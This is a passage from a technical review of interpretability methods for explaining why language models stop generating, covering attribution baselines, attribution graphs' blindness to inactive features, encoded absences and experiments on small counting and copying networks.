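The gradient with respect to $a$ is −5, so a plain gradient indicates that the feature matters. But gradient-times-input, a widely used score, multiplies −5 by an activation of 0, so the feature's score is 0 and the whole margin is attributed to the constant $b$. Integrated gradients from a baseline of $a=0$ gives the same result. From a baseline of $a=1$, it gives the feature a score of $(0-1)\times(-5)=5$, which equals $w$ and accounts for the rise in the margin from −2 to 3.

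The formula for integrated gradients contains the factor $x_i-x'_i$, so a feature at its baseline value always receives zero attribution, however much the output depends on it. Whether an absence can count as a cause depends on the baseline. Ancona and colleagues point out that gradient-times-input has an implicit baseline of zero. They also prove that several common methods, including integrated gradients and removing one input at a time, give identical results on linear models when all use a zero baseline. Agreement among these methods is therefore not evidence that an absence was irrelevant.

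Whether an attribution method detects an absence can depend on how the data encode it. In one example, Ancona and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, with background pixels coded as −1 and pen strokes as 1. On an image of a zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, which is a reasonable clue that the digit is a zero. This was possible because the baseline was 0 and the empty pixels were −1. If the background had been coded as 0, those pixels would have scored zero. Replacing one pixel at a time with 0 did not highlight the empty space, because each empty pixel had little effect on its own, though many together had a large effect. When the researchers removed pixels in order of their scores, the one-at-a-time ranking had more effect at first, but the integrated gradients ranking had more after about 20 pixels.

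*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys these methods, concludes that no attribution is free of assumptions, and recommends reporting the baseline along with the scores. Common baselines include all zeros, the average input, a random training example and a specially constructed reference such as a paraphrase. Different baselines can give different explanations of the same stop because each compares what happened with a different alternative.

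### A stop that involves both problems

A feature may be absent because another feature suppressed it. Suppose a user asks for exactly four planets, and the model has just written "Mars". Let $r=2$ be the evidence that more planets remain, and let $s=3$ be a signal that the list has reached the requested number. The "unfinished list" feature is $\text{ReLU}(r-s)$, and the stop margin is

$$f = 3-5\,\text{ReLU}(r-s).$$

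The signal $s$ keeps the feature off, so the margin is 3 and the output ends. Without the signal, the feature would be on at strength 2 and the margin would be −7. Here is how much credit various methods give to $s$ for the stop:

| Method | Credit to $s$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from $r=0$, $s=0$ | 0 |
| Gradient in the actual run, times the difference in $s$ from a run with $s=0$ | 0 |
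| Gradient in the run with $s=0$, times the same difference | 15 |
| Integrated gradients from $r=2$, $s=0$ | 10 |
| Removing $s$ and recomputing the margin | 10 |

The signal is present and strong, but it has turned the feature off, so the gradient cannot pass through that feature. Comparing the actual run with a suitable alternative doesn't solve this if the method still takes its gradient only in the actual run. Taking the gradient in the alternative run gives too large a score, because the first two units of $s$ turn the feature off and the third has no further effect. Integrated gradients works here because its path covers both where the feature is on and where it is off. Removing the signal also works, but removing the "unfinished list" feature has no effect, because its activation is already zero.

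### Doubtful baselines for text

A black image is a valid input to an image classifier, and people understand it as the absence of objects. Text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend setting every token's embedding to zero, though they admit that this isn't a valid input. They reason that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding can represent a word with no importance. For their translation model, they zeroed the embeddings of all tokens except the start and end markers.

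Zero embeddings are a more doubtful baseline for explaining why a model stopped. The model still computes an EOS logit for a prompt made of zeros, but training never taught it where such a prompt should end. The margin at the baseline, which integrated gradients uses as its reference point, is therefore close to arbitrary. The points along the path are also unlike the inputs used in training, since an embedding halfway between zero and "four" doesn't correspond to any word.

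A baseline made of padding tokens is also doubtful, since training normally ignores padding. If the EOS token serves as padding, the baseline is a string of end markers, which might affect the model's tendency to stop.

Deleting a token avoids invented embeddings but produces a different text. Deleting "four" from "List four planets" leaves a request with its own natural ending and shifts every later token one position earlier. Deleting "not" from "do not stop" reverses the instruction. Ancona and colleagues describe this kind of ambiguity, where the value that stands for a missing feature could also occur in a real input. For a question about length, replacing "four" with "eight" is usually better. The baseline is then a normal request, and the comparison is clearly about why the list ended here when it would have continued if the user had asked for eight.

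### Why attribution graphs omit inactive features

Attribution graphs are among the most detailed tools for tracing a model's computation on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents Anthropic's version. It uses a transcoder, a second network trained to approximate an MLP using a large set of features, few of which are active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about a hundred are typically active at each token position.

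For a given prompt, they hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed, so that features influence one another linearly. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, so the graph can account for how active the feature was.

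An inactive source has $a_s=0$, so all its outgoing edges are zero. The "unfinished list" feature has a connection of −5 to the stop margin, but its edge is $0\times(-5)=0$. The graph has nodes only for active features, so it also omits the incoming edge that would show what suppressed this one. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) also includes a node for a feature only if its activation is above zero.

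These graphs show some inhibition, but only while the suppressed feature remains active. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features in image-generating models, describes negative edges from active features that suppress a competing concept. If a suppressor lowers a feature from 2 to 0.5, the graph can show a negative edge. If it lowers the feature to 0, the feature and the edge both disappear from the graph, so complete suppression is harder to find than partial suppression.

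Ameisen and colleagues list this among the method's main limitations. In their example, features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why a model made up an answer, a researcher has to find out what kept the "can't answer" features off. Researchers who already suspect that an inactive feature matters can add it to the graph by hand. The "unfinished list" feature would then have incoming edges of 2 from the evidence that planets remain and −3 from the signal that the number is complete, for a pre-activation of −1. But adding features by hand gives up part of the method's appeal, its ability to reveal mechanisms nobody had thought to look for.

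Studying the connections across all prompts has the same difficulty. Many of those connections are spurious, and a natural way to filter them is to keep only pairs of features that are often active together. But if one feature always turns another off, the two are never active together, so the filter would discard the inhibitory connection that matters here.

A graph can also fail when the relevant features are active. The transcoder reproduces the original network imperfectly, and error nodes stand for whatever it misses. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Features related to refusal were active just before the reply, but almost all the graph's nodes at the request's tokens were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the words that caused it. In a later review by several laboratories,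 Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that error nodes often block the important paths.

### What attention attributions add

Holding attention patterns fixed hides another kind of absence. An edge between two token positions depends on how much the later position attends to the earlier one. If a head barely attends to the word "eight" in a request, edges from "eight" through that head are close to zero, and the graph doesn't show why the head didn't attend to it.

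Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) addressed part of this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of the state at the query position and the state at the key position. They split both states into features, so the score becomes a sum over pairs of features. Some pairs lower the score, so the method can show which active features kept a head from attending to a position.

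They applied this to a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads responded to statements that fit together and another to statements that clashed. "Banana" combined with "yellow" raised the scores of the first set and lowered those of the second. Replacing "yellow" with "red" reversed both effects. The method could therefore explain why the heads for clashes did not respond when the statement was true. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the heads' input, the model's answer changed from yes to no.

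The split explains a score, but the attention a position receives also depends on the scores of every other position. Kamath and colleagues note that they have no automatic way to pick out the important inhibitory effects, so someone still has to look through the list. Each term multiplies two activations, so an inactive feature contributes nothing. The method can therefore explain why a head ignored a word if an active feature pushed its attention away, but it can't directly explain this if the feature that would have attracted attention was inactive.

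### Remedies and their costs

The most practical remedy is to run the model on a second prompt in which the missing feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues compared questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented "Michael Batkin" and examined only the features that were active for at least one of the two names. This left them a manageable number to examine instead of millions of inactive features.

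In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) study how a model chooses between "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". With paired prompts, they score each neuron by multiplying its gradient by the difference between its activations on the two prompts. Without pairs, they use a zero baseline and multiply the gradient by the activation alone. A neuron that is silent after "The parents" but active after "The parent" can receive credit on the first prompt only in the paired version, because its activation there is zero.

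One drawback, as Arora and colleagues note, is that for many behaviours nobody knows which pair of prompts to construct. A pair also reveals only causes that differ between its prompts. Comparing a request for four planets with a request for eight can show the effect of the number, but not of the list format, which both prompts share. Comparing prompts also does not by itself fix the attribution for units that are off. Arora and colleagues prefer *RelP* to integrated gradients, partly because it needs one backward pass instead of the ten they used for integrated gradients. But *RelP* holds each nonlinear function at its slope in the actual run, so little or no credit can pass through a unit that is off in that run.

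Another remedy is to explain the pre-activation instead of the activation. For the unit $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)$ at $(0,0)$, the pre-activation is −2 and its gradient with respect to each input is 1, so the researcher learns which inputs would raise it and how far it is from the threshold. This is easy once someone has chosen the unit. But almost every feature in a large transcoder is inactive at any moment, and each has a pre-activation to explain. To find out which features' inactivity matters, the researcher also has to know what each feature would have done if it had been active.

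In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) search for such features in image classifiers by computing attributions for a class on images of other classes. A concept that counts against the class is likely to appear in some of those images and receive a negative score. The same idea could work for stops. A researcher could compute attributions to the stop margin after "Earth", where the list continued, and look for features that lowered the margin. If any of these features are absent after "Mars", their absence may explain why the list ended there. Hesse and colleagues caution that a negative score does not prove that a network relies on an absence, because attributions can be noisy.

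The direct test is to turn a candidate feature on after "Mars" and see whether the list continues. This avoids the gradient but requires choosing a strength, and a strength outside the normal range may produce behaviour that never occurs in normal use. Setting the feature to its average over many prompts stays closer to the normal range and turns an inactive feature on slightly. But the effect may be too small to notice, because a feature that is active on 1 percent of prompts at strength 10 has an average of only 0.1.

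Without a candidate, the search takes many runs. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active, by removing active features and recording which inactive ones turn on. With a hundred active features at each of 20 positions, removing them one at a time takes 2,000 runs. That would still miss a feature that two suppressors each keep inactive on their own. Testing every pair would take about two million runs.

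## Tests of attribution methods on networks with known absences

If an attribution method finds that a word did not contribute to a large language model's stopping, it is hard to tell whether the word had no effect or the method failed to detect its effect. Small networks allow a fairer test because researchers can set the weights by hand, or work out the learned rule from them, and so know the correct explanation. The networks in these tests classify images or strings of letters and do not generate text, so the results apply to the EOS token only by analogy.

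### What an encoded absence is

Hesse and colleagues use the term "encoded absence" for a unit that is more active when a concept is missing, because the concept's presence suppresses it. Let $C=1$ if an input contains the concept and $C=0$ if it does not, with the rest of the input, $x$, unchanged. A unit with activation $z$ encodes the absence of the concept if

$$z(x, C=1) < z(x, C=0).$$

A unit meets the definition if its activation falls when we intervene on an input by adding the concept and changing nothing else. A unit that doesn't respond to the concept doesn't qualify. Being usually active on inputs without the concept isn't enough either, because that could be a coincidence in the data.

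A network can build such a unit by combining a negative connection from a unit that detects the concept with a source of positive drive. The drive keeps the new unit active when the concept is missing, and can come from another concept, an average over the previous layer or a constant. Without it, a ReLU unit would output zero whether or not the concept was there. The stop margin $3-5a$, where $a$ is the activation of an "unfinished list" feature, has the same two parts, a constant drive of 3 and a suppressing weight of −5.

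### Two small networks that respond to something missing

Hesse and colleagues first built by hand a motion detector modelled on neurons in the fruit fly. It takes two consecutive video frames as input. The first layer detects rightward and leftward movement, and one output subtracts the leftward signal from the rightward one, so it responds to rightward movement as long as no leftward movement cancels it.

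On a video with only rightward movement, integrated gradients highlighted only that movement, as did a search for the pieces of video that most activated the output. Both results are correct but incomplete, because they would be the same for a detector that ignored leftward movement.

Two changes to the standard methods revealed the missing half of the rule. Non-target attribution explains the same output on inputs from other classes. On a video with movement in both directions, it gave the leftward movement a negative score. Minimisation searches for inputs that make a unit's activation as low as possible, and it also found leftward movement. The search has to use the pre-activation because a ReLU sets every negative value to zero.

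In a second test, the network learned its own weights. It had to tell images containing one green pixel from images containing none, and every image also had 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels. The output for "no green pixel" learned a positive connection from the other colours and a negative one from green, as in the construction. On an image without green, integrated gradients highlighted the other pixels, which were irrelevant to the right answer. A method that looks for the smallest swap between two images picked out the green pixel, but could not show whether the network relied on its presence or its absence. Non-target attribution gave the green pixel a negative score. Adding a green pixel to images that had none lowered the average activation of the "no green pixel" output from 0.22 to −0.11, which confirmed that green suppressed it.

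Training did not always succeed, so Hesse and colleagues ran it five times and reported the best network. The experiment shows that a network can learn to encode an absence, but not how often this happens. Non-target attribution also revealed an effect they had not planned: the other colours counted against the "green pixel" output, although they carry no information about the class. The weights confirmed that the network had learned this, so an absence that a network really encodes may not be a sensible rule.

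### Absences in larger image classifiers

Nobody knows the full rule inside a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so Hesse and colleagues tested for suppression directly. They studied the channels in a network's last layer. A channel is a unit that the network applies at every position in the image. For each channel, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with one of the patches that activated the channel least. In ResNet-50, the figures were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The least activating patches significantly suppressed, in the statistical sense, all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 units in ViT-B/16, a transformer.

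These counts are less surprising than they look, because the researchers chose the patches for their low activation and the definition accepts any pattern that lowers a unit, whether or not a person would recognise it as a concept. Whether the suppression changes the network's answers matters more. The researchers pasted eight patches into each correctly classified image, choosing those that least activated its most important channel. ResNet-50 changed its answer 84 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for random patches. But a patch showing another animal is also evidence for that animal. When the researchers let the patches lower activations but not raise any, the rates were 8.2 percent for the chosen patches and 3.5 percent for random ones. Suppression alone therefore had a modest effect, though patches chosen to suppress more than one channel might have had a larger one.

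An experiment on photographs of skin lesions shows what can happen when researchers overlook an absence. In the training set, a colourful patch appeared beside every benign lesion but no malignant one. A common correction penalises the network during training if the patch contributes to the "benign" output. Hesse and colleagues also penalised its contribution to the "malignant" output.

| Training | Accuracy with no patches | Accuracy with patches only on malignant lesions |
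|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51% | 2% |
| Penalty on "benign" only | 77% | 41% |
| Penalty on both outputs | 81% | 59% |

With the penalty on "benign" only, the network still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Adding the second penalty raised accuracy on photographs without patches to 81 percent, the same as a network trained on unbiased photographs. Hesse and colleagues conclude that they had removed the bias, but this seems too strong, because their best network recognised 88 percent of malignant lesions without a patch and only 43 percent of those with one.

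### What a negative score can mean

A negative attribution alone does not prove an encoded absence, as the figures reported by Hesse and colleagues show. In the lesion network, malignant photographs with no patch already had an average negative attribution of 927 for the "malignant" output, and adding a patch raised it to 1,469. In ResNet-50, the average was 178 for images chosen because they should suppress a channel and 112 for randomly chosen images. A researcher who saw only the scores could easily mistake the background level for a finding. The fall in activation when Hesse and colleagues added the concept is better evidence.

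Even when an input really does suppress a model's output, it may carry little information about the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with what a model predicts but help it cancel noise in other inputs. Suppose one microphone records a voice plus a hum and another records only the hum. A model that subtracts the second recording from the first gets a clean voice. Attribution gives the second microphone a negative score, and that microphone meets the definition of an encoded absence, but its silence is not evidence that anyone is speaking.

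The sign of a score also means different things in different methods. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) trained small convolutional networks and two-layer transformers on logical tasks such as AND, OR and XOR, and included inputs that had no bearing on the answer. None of the 14 methods they tested consistently ranked the inputs needed for an answer above the irrelevant ones. Integrated gradients did best but still failed on about 26 percent of samples, averaged over the classes. It worked better when the researchers ignored the signs of its scores, whereas DeepLIFT worked best when they set negative scores to zero. Many methods also had more trouble when an answer depended on all the inputs together. An OR gate that outputs "false" is one such case, and a simple example of absence, because every input has to be off.

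### Counters that return to zero

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of four LSTMs by hand. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control how much of its state it keeps and how much it adds at each step. One of the four reads a string of a's and b's and answers "true" if there are more a's than b's. Its state is a counter that goes up by a fixed amount for each "a" and down by the same amount for each "b". The score for "true" rises with the counter, while the score for "false" is constant.

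A natural way for a network to decide when to stop is to count down to zero. Suppose a request for four planets sets a counter to 4 and each planet listed subtracts 1. After the fourth planet, "Mars", the counter is at 0 and the list should end. The counter was also at 0 before the request, but the 0 after "Mars" results from adding 4 for the request and subtracting 1 for each of the four planets.

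Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works badly when a counter is at zero. It starts from an output's score and passes it backwards, dividing it among the inputs to each unit in proportion to their contributions. A counter at zero contributes nothing, so it receives no credit and passes none on to the letters that brought it to zero. For the string "aaabbb", every letter scored zero. For "aabbb", only the last "b" received any credit, because the counter had returned to zero just before it. Gradient-times-input and integrated gradients correctly gave the a's positive scores and the b's negative ones.

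Hao checked the cause by loosening the gates so that the counter no longer returned exactly to zero. LRP gave blank scores to the balanced part of 22 percent of test strings when the leftover value was about 0.0005, and of 99.8 percent when it was about 0.000003. Both networks classified every string correctly, so the leftover value affected the scores but not the answers.

When Hao applied the methods to the score for "false", every one gave all zeros, because that score is a constant that the letters cannot affect. The network outputs "false" when the score for "true" is too low, much as a language model can stop because the comma's logit fell while the EOS logit stayed the same. Explaining the difference between the two scores would capture the letters' effect.

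Gradient-times-input failed on another task, in which the network has to find certain pairs of letters in order, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it. The network counts letters and completed pairs, and a setting controls how saturated its counting steps are. At high saturation, gradient-times-input gave every letter of "accb" a score of zero, although the answer depends on the "a" and the "b". Integrated gradients still gave non-zero scores at the highest saturation Hao tried.

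That success depended on how the network did the task. Hao built a second network that gives the same answers by moving between a fixed set of states instead of counting. To compare the methods, Hao repeatedly removed the highest-scoring letter until no pair was left. On average, this would remove 42.7 percent of a string with the best possible ranking and 96.1 percent with a random one. With integrated gradients, it removed 47.5 percent on the counting network but 94.9 percent on the other. Good results on one network are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another, even for the same task.

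The test closest to a stop uses a network that reads brackets and predicts which closing bracket should come next, or "none" if nothing is left open. All the gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, gave zero everywhere, because the network's switches are so steep that their gradients vanish. Gentler switches would not have solved the problem for "none", because Hao's baseline, an all-zero input, also leaves nothing open, so the network's output is the same at both ends of the path from baseline to input. A baseline for a language model could fail in the same way if it also leaves the model with nothing more to write.

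### Inhibition that cancels excitation

*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) questions the value of studying the inputs that push a ReLU unit in an image classifier lowest, since the unit outputs zero whether its pre-activation is −1 or −100. In the paper's experiment, 48 people looked at images that strongly activated a feature and then tried to pick out the image that suppressed it most. They did significantly better for an early layer than for middle and late ones, where the most suppressing images seemed to have little to do with what the feature detects.

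Hamblin and colleagues looked instead for images that both excite and suppress a feature, which they call maximally tense. Suppose one image excites a feature by 9 and suppresses it by 10, while another only suppresses it by 1. Both images give a pre-activation of −1, so the feature is off, but only in the first did suppression keep it from turning on. To find such images, they multiplied the gradient by the activation for each unit in an earlier layer, then added up the positive and negative results separately.

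The objection applies to minimisation but does not invalidate it. Hesse and colleagues found that the least activating patches for some late channels came from similar animals, but they picked three of the eight candidates by hand for each illustration. Their pasting experiment is better evidence. They pasted suppressing patches into images that already excited the channel, in effect making tense images.

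Hamblin and colleagues tested their approach on a small network that computes XOR for six separate pairs of inputs. XOR is true when exactly one input of a pair is on. When both are on, one hidden unit excites the output and another suppresses it, and the method correctly showed both effects. But when the researchers gave the network too few hidden units to represent the pairs separately, inputs from unrelated pairs also produced large positive and negative scores. Features now shared units, which is called superposition, and the network was using negative weights to cancel the interference between them. Large opposing scores can therefore result from superposition rather than from the rule the network computes.

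### From images and counters to the EOS token

The construction needs only a negative connection and some positive drive, and language models have both. Non-target attribution is also easy to apply to language models, at steps where the text continued. Hesse and colleagues suggest using it to find concepts that inhibit a next-token prediction, but they tested only image classifiers.

Minimisation transfers less well. The stop margin is probably lowest in places such as the middle of a word or just after "the", where almost nothing could make a text end. A search for the lowest margin would mostly find these places and do little to explain why a list broke off after "Mars". Searching for steps where some components push strongly towards EOS and others strongly against it looks more promising. Superposition would still produce false leads, so a researcher would have to change a suspected suppressor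 and see whether the output still ends.

The ReLU asymmetry holds only partly in many language models, because their smoother activation functions let some signal through below zero. One of these functions, SiLU, outputs about −0.27 at a pre-activation of −1 and about −0.03 at −5, so a mildly suppressed unit passes on more than a strongly suppressed one. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, show that models use this range. In three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they chose about 1 percent of the neurons in each layer for their unusual distributions of values and set only those neurons' negative pre-activations to zero. The models became much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Doing the same to 20 to 50 percent of the most ordinary neurons harmed general prediction about as much but left grammar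 largely intact. A unit below zero in such a model can therefore carry information, so it can't be assumed to be off.

Language models can also suppress an outcome without any negative weight. Hamblin and colleagues note that softmax is a form of inhibition. A word with a high logit lowers the EOS probability, and a search for negative connections into the EOS logit would miss this effect.

The results from Hao's counters are the least certain to apply to transformers, because Hao chose the mechanism instead of letting a network learn one. A transformer might spread a count over many units, or look back over the list at each step instead of keeping a running total. No single value would then have to return to zero, and LRP might not give the blank scores it gave for Hao's counters.

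## Experiments on small networks trained to stop

Hao set the weights of the counting networks by hand, and those networks classified strings rather than generating them. Other researchers have trained small networks, most of them recurrent, to generate a sequence and end it with the EOS token, then examined what the networks had learned.

### Counting up and back to zero

In an early study of this kind, *Why Neural Translations Are the Right Length*, Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016) examined LSTMs that read a source sentence and then wrote its translation. Some units behaved much like a counter, with values that moved steadily one way while the network read the source and back while it wrote the translation. The EOS probability rose as the count returned to zero.

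Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) explain in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* that LSTMs are well suited to counting because their memory cells can add or subtract a fixed amount at each step without an upper limit. A GRU, a simpler recurrent network, keeps its values between −1 and 1, so it can count only over a limited range. They trained both kinds of network to recognise strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, with up to 100 of each. The LSTM was reliable up to 256 of each, then began to accept strings with one "b" too many because its steps up and down were slightly unequal. For example, a counter that rises by 0.99 for each "a" and falls by 0.98 for each "b" is a full step away from zero after 100 of each. In a network that generates text, such drift could make an output one token too long. The GRU accepted strings with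 an extra "b" once there were more than 38 a's, well within its training range.

A unit that tracks the count does not necessarily control when the network stops. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) tested for this control in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*. Their GRUs and LSTMs read between 1 and 20 items, then a trigger token, and had to write one response per item followed by EOS. The researchers looked for a part of the state that held a count, rising with each item and falling with each response, and copied it from one run into another. If that part controls stopping, copying it from a run with three responses left into a run with seven left should make the second run write three responses and stop.

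In networks given different tokens for items and responses, these swaps moved the ending largely as predicted, though less reliably for large counts. In one LSTM with 20 units, two units followed the count closely, but copying only those two gave the predicted output in 39.9 percent of trials because the count was spread over many units. Plotting units that follow a count, as was done for the translation networks, can therefore be a poor way to choose which units to change.

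### Training with and without the EOS token

Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, studied how learning to predict EOS affects what else a network learns. They trained pairs of networks on the same data, except that every example ended with an EOS token for one network and had none for the other.

The simplest task used strings of two kinds of bracket, nested up to 4, 6 or 8 levels deep. LSTMs with 20 to 40 units trained on strings of 88 to 116 tokens for the shallowest nesting and on longer strings for deeper nesting. The test strings were about ten times as long. At each point where a bracket could close, the network passed if it gave the correct type more than 80 percent of the probability it assigned to closing brackets. The scores are averaged over different distances between the opening and closing brackets.

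| Maximum depth | Trained with EOS | Trained without EOS | Without EOS, random number of final tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Networks trained to predict EOS were worse at choosing the right bracket in long strings than networks trained without it, even though the choice does not require knowing when the string will end. To look for the reason, Newman and colleagues plotted the networks' states along the two directions in which the states varied most. In both kinds of network, the states formed clusters, one for each combination of brackets still open. In the networks trained with EOS, the clusters were stretched by position, with states from early in the string at one end and those from late in the string at the other. Newman and colleagues call these stretched clusters length manifolds.

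A plot of the network's states would show several long streaks. The state jumps between streaks as brackets open and close, and moves along them as the string gets longer. On strings longer than any in training, the state moves past the ends of the streaks, and the jumps become unreliable.

Tracking position helped the networks predict the training strings, which were all long, so EOS never appeared early. Position was also useful without EOS, though less so, because every string ended with a closing bracket, which made closing brackets more common near the end. Newman and colleagues removed this cue by cutting a random number of tokens from the end of each string, and the resulting scores were perfect (last column of the table). This is good evidence that cues to the ending harm performance on longer strings. The role of the length manifolds is less certain, because the researchers did not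 intervene on the states.

A bracket string may end only when every bracket is closed. Newman and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise these legal endpoints from the states of networks trained without EOS. The probe was perfectly accurate at the training lengths and 92 to 100 percent accurate at ten times those lengths, compared with 90 to 97 percent at the longer lengths for networks trained with EOS. A network can therefore represent where a string could end without having learned to end it. But a string may close all its brackets many times before it ends, so the probe does not identify a decision to stop.

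#### Length attractors

The second task, SCAN, is to translate commands such as "jump twice" into lists of actions. Newman and colleagues trained models on outputs up to a chosen length and tested them on longer ones. To separate content errors from stopping errors, they also blocked the EOS token and ended each output at the correct length.

| Longest training output | With EOS, network stops itself | With EOS, correct length imposed | Without EOS, correct length imposed |
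|---|---|---|---|
| 22 actions | 16% | 18% | 61% |
| 26 actions | 61% | 71% | 83% |
| 40 actions | 85% | 95% | 100% |

With the shortest training outputs, blocking EOS raised the LSTM's accuracy by only two percentage points. The network kept generating actions, but tended to repeat the last one or add irrelevant ones. In the plots, once EOS became the most likely token, the network's state stayed in one cluster instead of moving between the clusters for different actions. Newman and colleagues call this cluster a length attractor. Networks trained without EOS didn't have one and could often complete the command. One likely reason for the attractor is that nothing follows EOS in the training data, so a network has no examples of how to leave that state.

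This matters for a common test of early stopping, which is to ban the EOS token and see what the model writes. Even if the model writes nonsense, it might have been able to produce the missing content if its state had not already settled into the one for ending.

In one example that required 48 actions, the state reached the attractor at position 33, although no training output was longer than 22, so the attractor did not simply mark the longest training length. The plots captured less than a third of the variation in the states and may have missed other differences between the networks.

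The effect was much weaker in translation from German to English. On sentences longer than those in training, networks trained without EOS scored between 0.2 points lower and 1.3 points higher than networks trained with it on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation that runs from 0 to 100. The networks trained with EOS stopped too soon. For an LSTM trained on sentences of up to 15 tokens, blocking EOS and choosing the best length raised the score on longer sentences from 7.2 to 11.8. But learning to predict EOS had made the networks' choice of words little worse. Newman and colleagues suggest that real sentences contain subtler signs of length, which networks learn to use to track position whether or not they are trained with EOS.

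### A countdown shared by different instructions

In Dräger's experiments, a network reads eight symbols, each one of sixteen possible tokens, and then an instruction to copy the sequence two, three or four times. It has to write the copies and then EOS, so the instruction determines the correct stopping point. The network receives no input after the instruction, not even its own output, so its state at that moment determines everything it will write, including when it will stop.

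The stop margin stays negative until the copies are complete. Dräger's hitting time, the number of steps until it turns positive, is

$$\tau(h)=\min\{u\ge 0: m(F^u(h))>0\}.$$

Here $h$ is the current state, $F$ is one step of the network and $m$ is the stop margin. With $n$ copies left to finish and $p$ symbols of the current copy written, a correct network has $\tau=8n-p$ steps left. A request for four copies starts at 32, and a request for three starts at 24. After two copies in the first case and one in the second, both requests have 16 steps left.

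Comparing these two cases distinguishes elapsed position from steps remaining, because one network has written 16 symbols and the other 8, but both should write 16 more. Dräger compared such pairs in five recurrent networks, each with 128 tanh units. On average, the distance between the paired states was only 16.5 percent of the distance between states one copy apart, but at the worst combination of count and position it was 86 percent.

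One can draw this mechanism as a spiral ramp with one turn for each copy. The position around the turn determines which of the eight symbols comes next, and the height corresponds to the number of copies left. A request for four copies starts the state one turn higher than a request for three, and both then follow nearly the same route down to EOS. The shape of each turn depends on the stored sequence, but the change from one level to the next is similar for all sequences.

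#### How the instruction reaches the ending

Dräger also followed the effect of the instruction from step to step. Take two runs with the same sequence but different counts, and let $\Delta_t$ be the difference between their states. Then

$$\Delta_{t+1}=D_{t+1}W_h\Delta_t.$$

The network's recurrent weights, $W_h$, first mix the differences across units. The diagonal matrix $D_{t+1}$ then multiplies each unit's difference by the average slope of tanh between the unit's pre-activations in the two runs. *DeepLIFT* uses the same kind of average slope. If a unit's pre-activation is 2 in one run and 0 in the other, the difference after tanh is 0.96. Using the gradient at 2 instead would give a difference of only 0.14.

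To find out which aspects of this scaling mattered, Dräger replaced the slopes and recalculated the outputs without feeding the altered states back into the network. With no scaling, none of the outputs matched the originals. Moving the slopes to the wrong units left 1 percent matching, and using the average slopes from other sequences at the same step left 86 percent matching. Each unit therefore has its own schedule of strong and weak scaling, which is largely the same whatever the network is copying.

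#### Removing one copy

If the drop from one level of the ramp to the next is similar for all sequences, a researcher should be able to learn it from some sequences and apply it to others. Dräger did this at the boundaries between copies. For each of 256 sequences, he paired the state with $n$ copies left with the state at the same output step when the instruction had asked for one copy fewer. From these pairs he fitted the map

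$$T(h)=h+\bar{\delta}+M(h-\bar{h}),$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average change between paired states, $\bar{h}$ is the average starting state, and the matrix $M$ adjusts the change to the particular state. On new sequences, the network stopped exactly one copy early in 99.5 percent of cases after this shift. It wrote the entire shortened output correctly in 94.4 percent. Adding only the average change for the same count and boundary still gave 72.8 percent, so most of the shift does not depend on the stored sequence.

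Part of this success follows from the design, because nothing enters the network after the instruction. A state that exactly matches one from a shorter run therefore has to produce the shorter output. The finding is that a simple map, fitted on other sequences, gets close enough to the right state. As a control, Dräger shuffled the target states among the sequences before fitting the map. The network still stopped at the intended step 45.6 percent of the time, but only 4.9 percent of its symbols were correct, which is about the rate expected from guessing among sixteen tokens.

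Dräger concludes that the shared representation "causally determines" the stopping time. This is true of the state as a whole, but the map does not isolate a separate counter within it. The experiment also cannot distinguish a single countdown from a pair of counters, one for copies and one for position, because every sequence has eight symbols. Varying the sequence length would distinguish them.

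The solution also varied between networks. Dräger trained five more networks on requests for one to six copies, and four learned the task. In two of those four, the states were organised the same way at every count, while in the other two, the states at high counts still depended considerably on the original instruction.

### Rotations that line up at the end

Dräger also trained a linear state space model (SSM) on the same task. An SSM is also recurrent, but the linear version updates its state without a nonlinear function such as tanh. The 128 numbers in this network's state form 64 pairs, and each pair gives the position of a point in a plane. At every step, the network rotates each point by its own fixed angle and rescales the point's distance from the centre.

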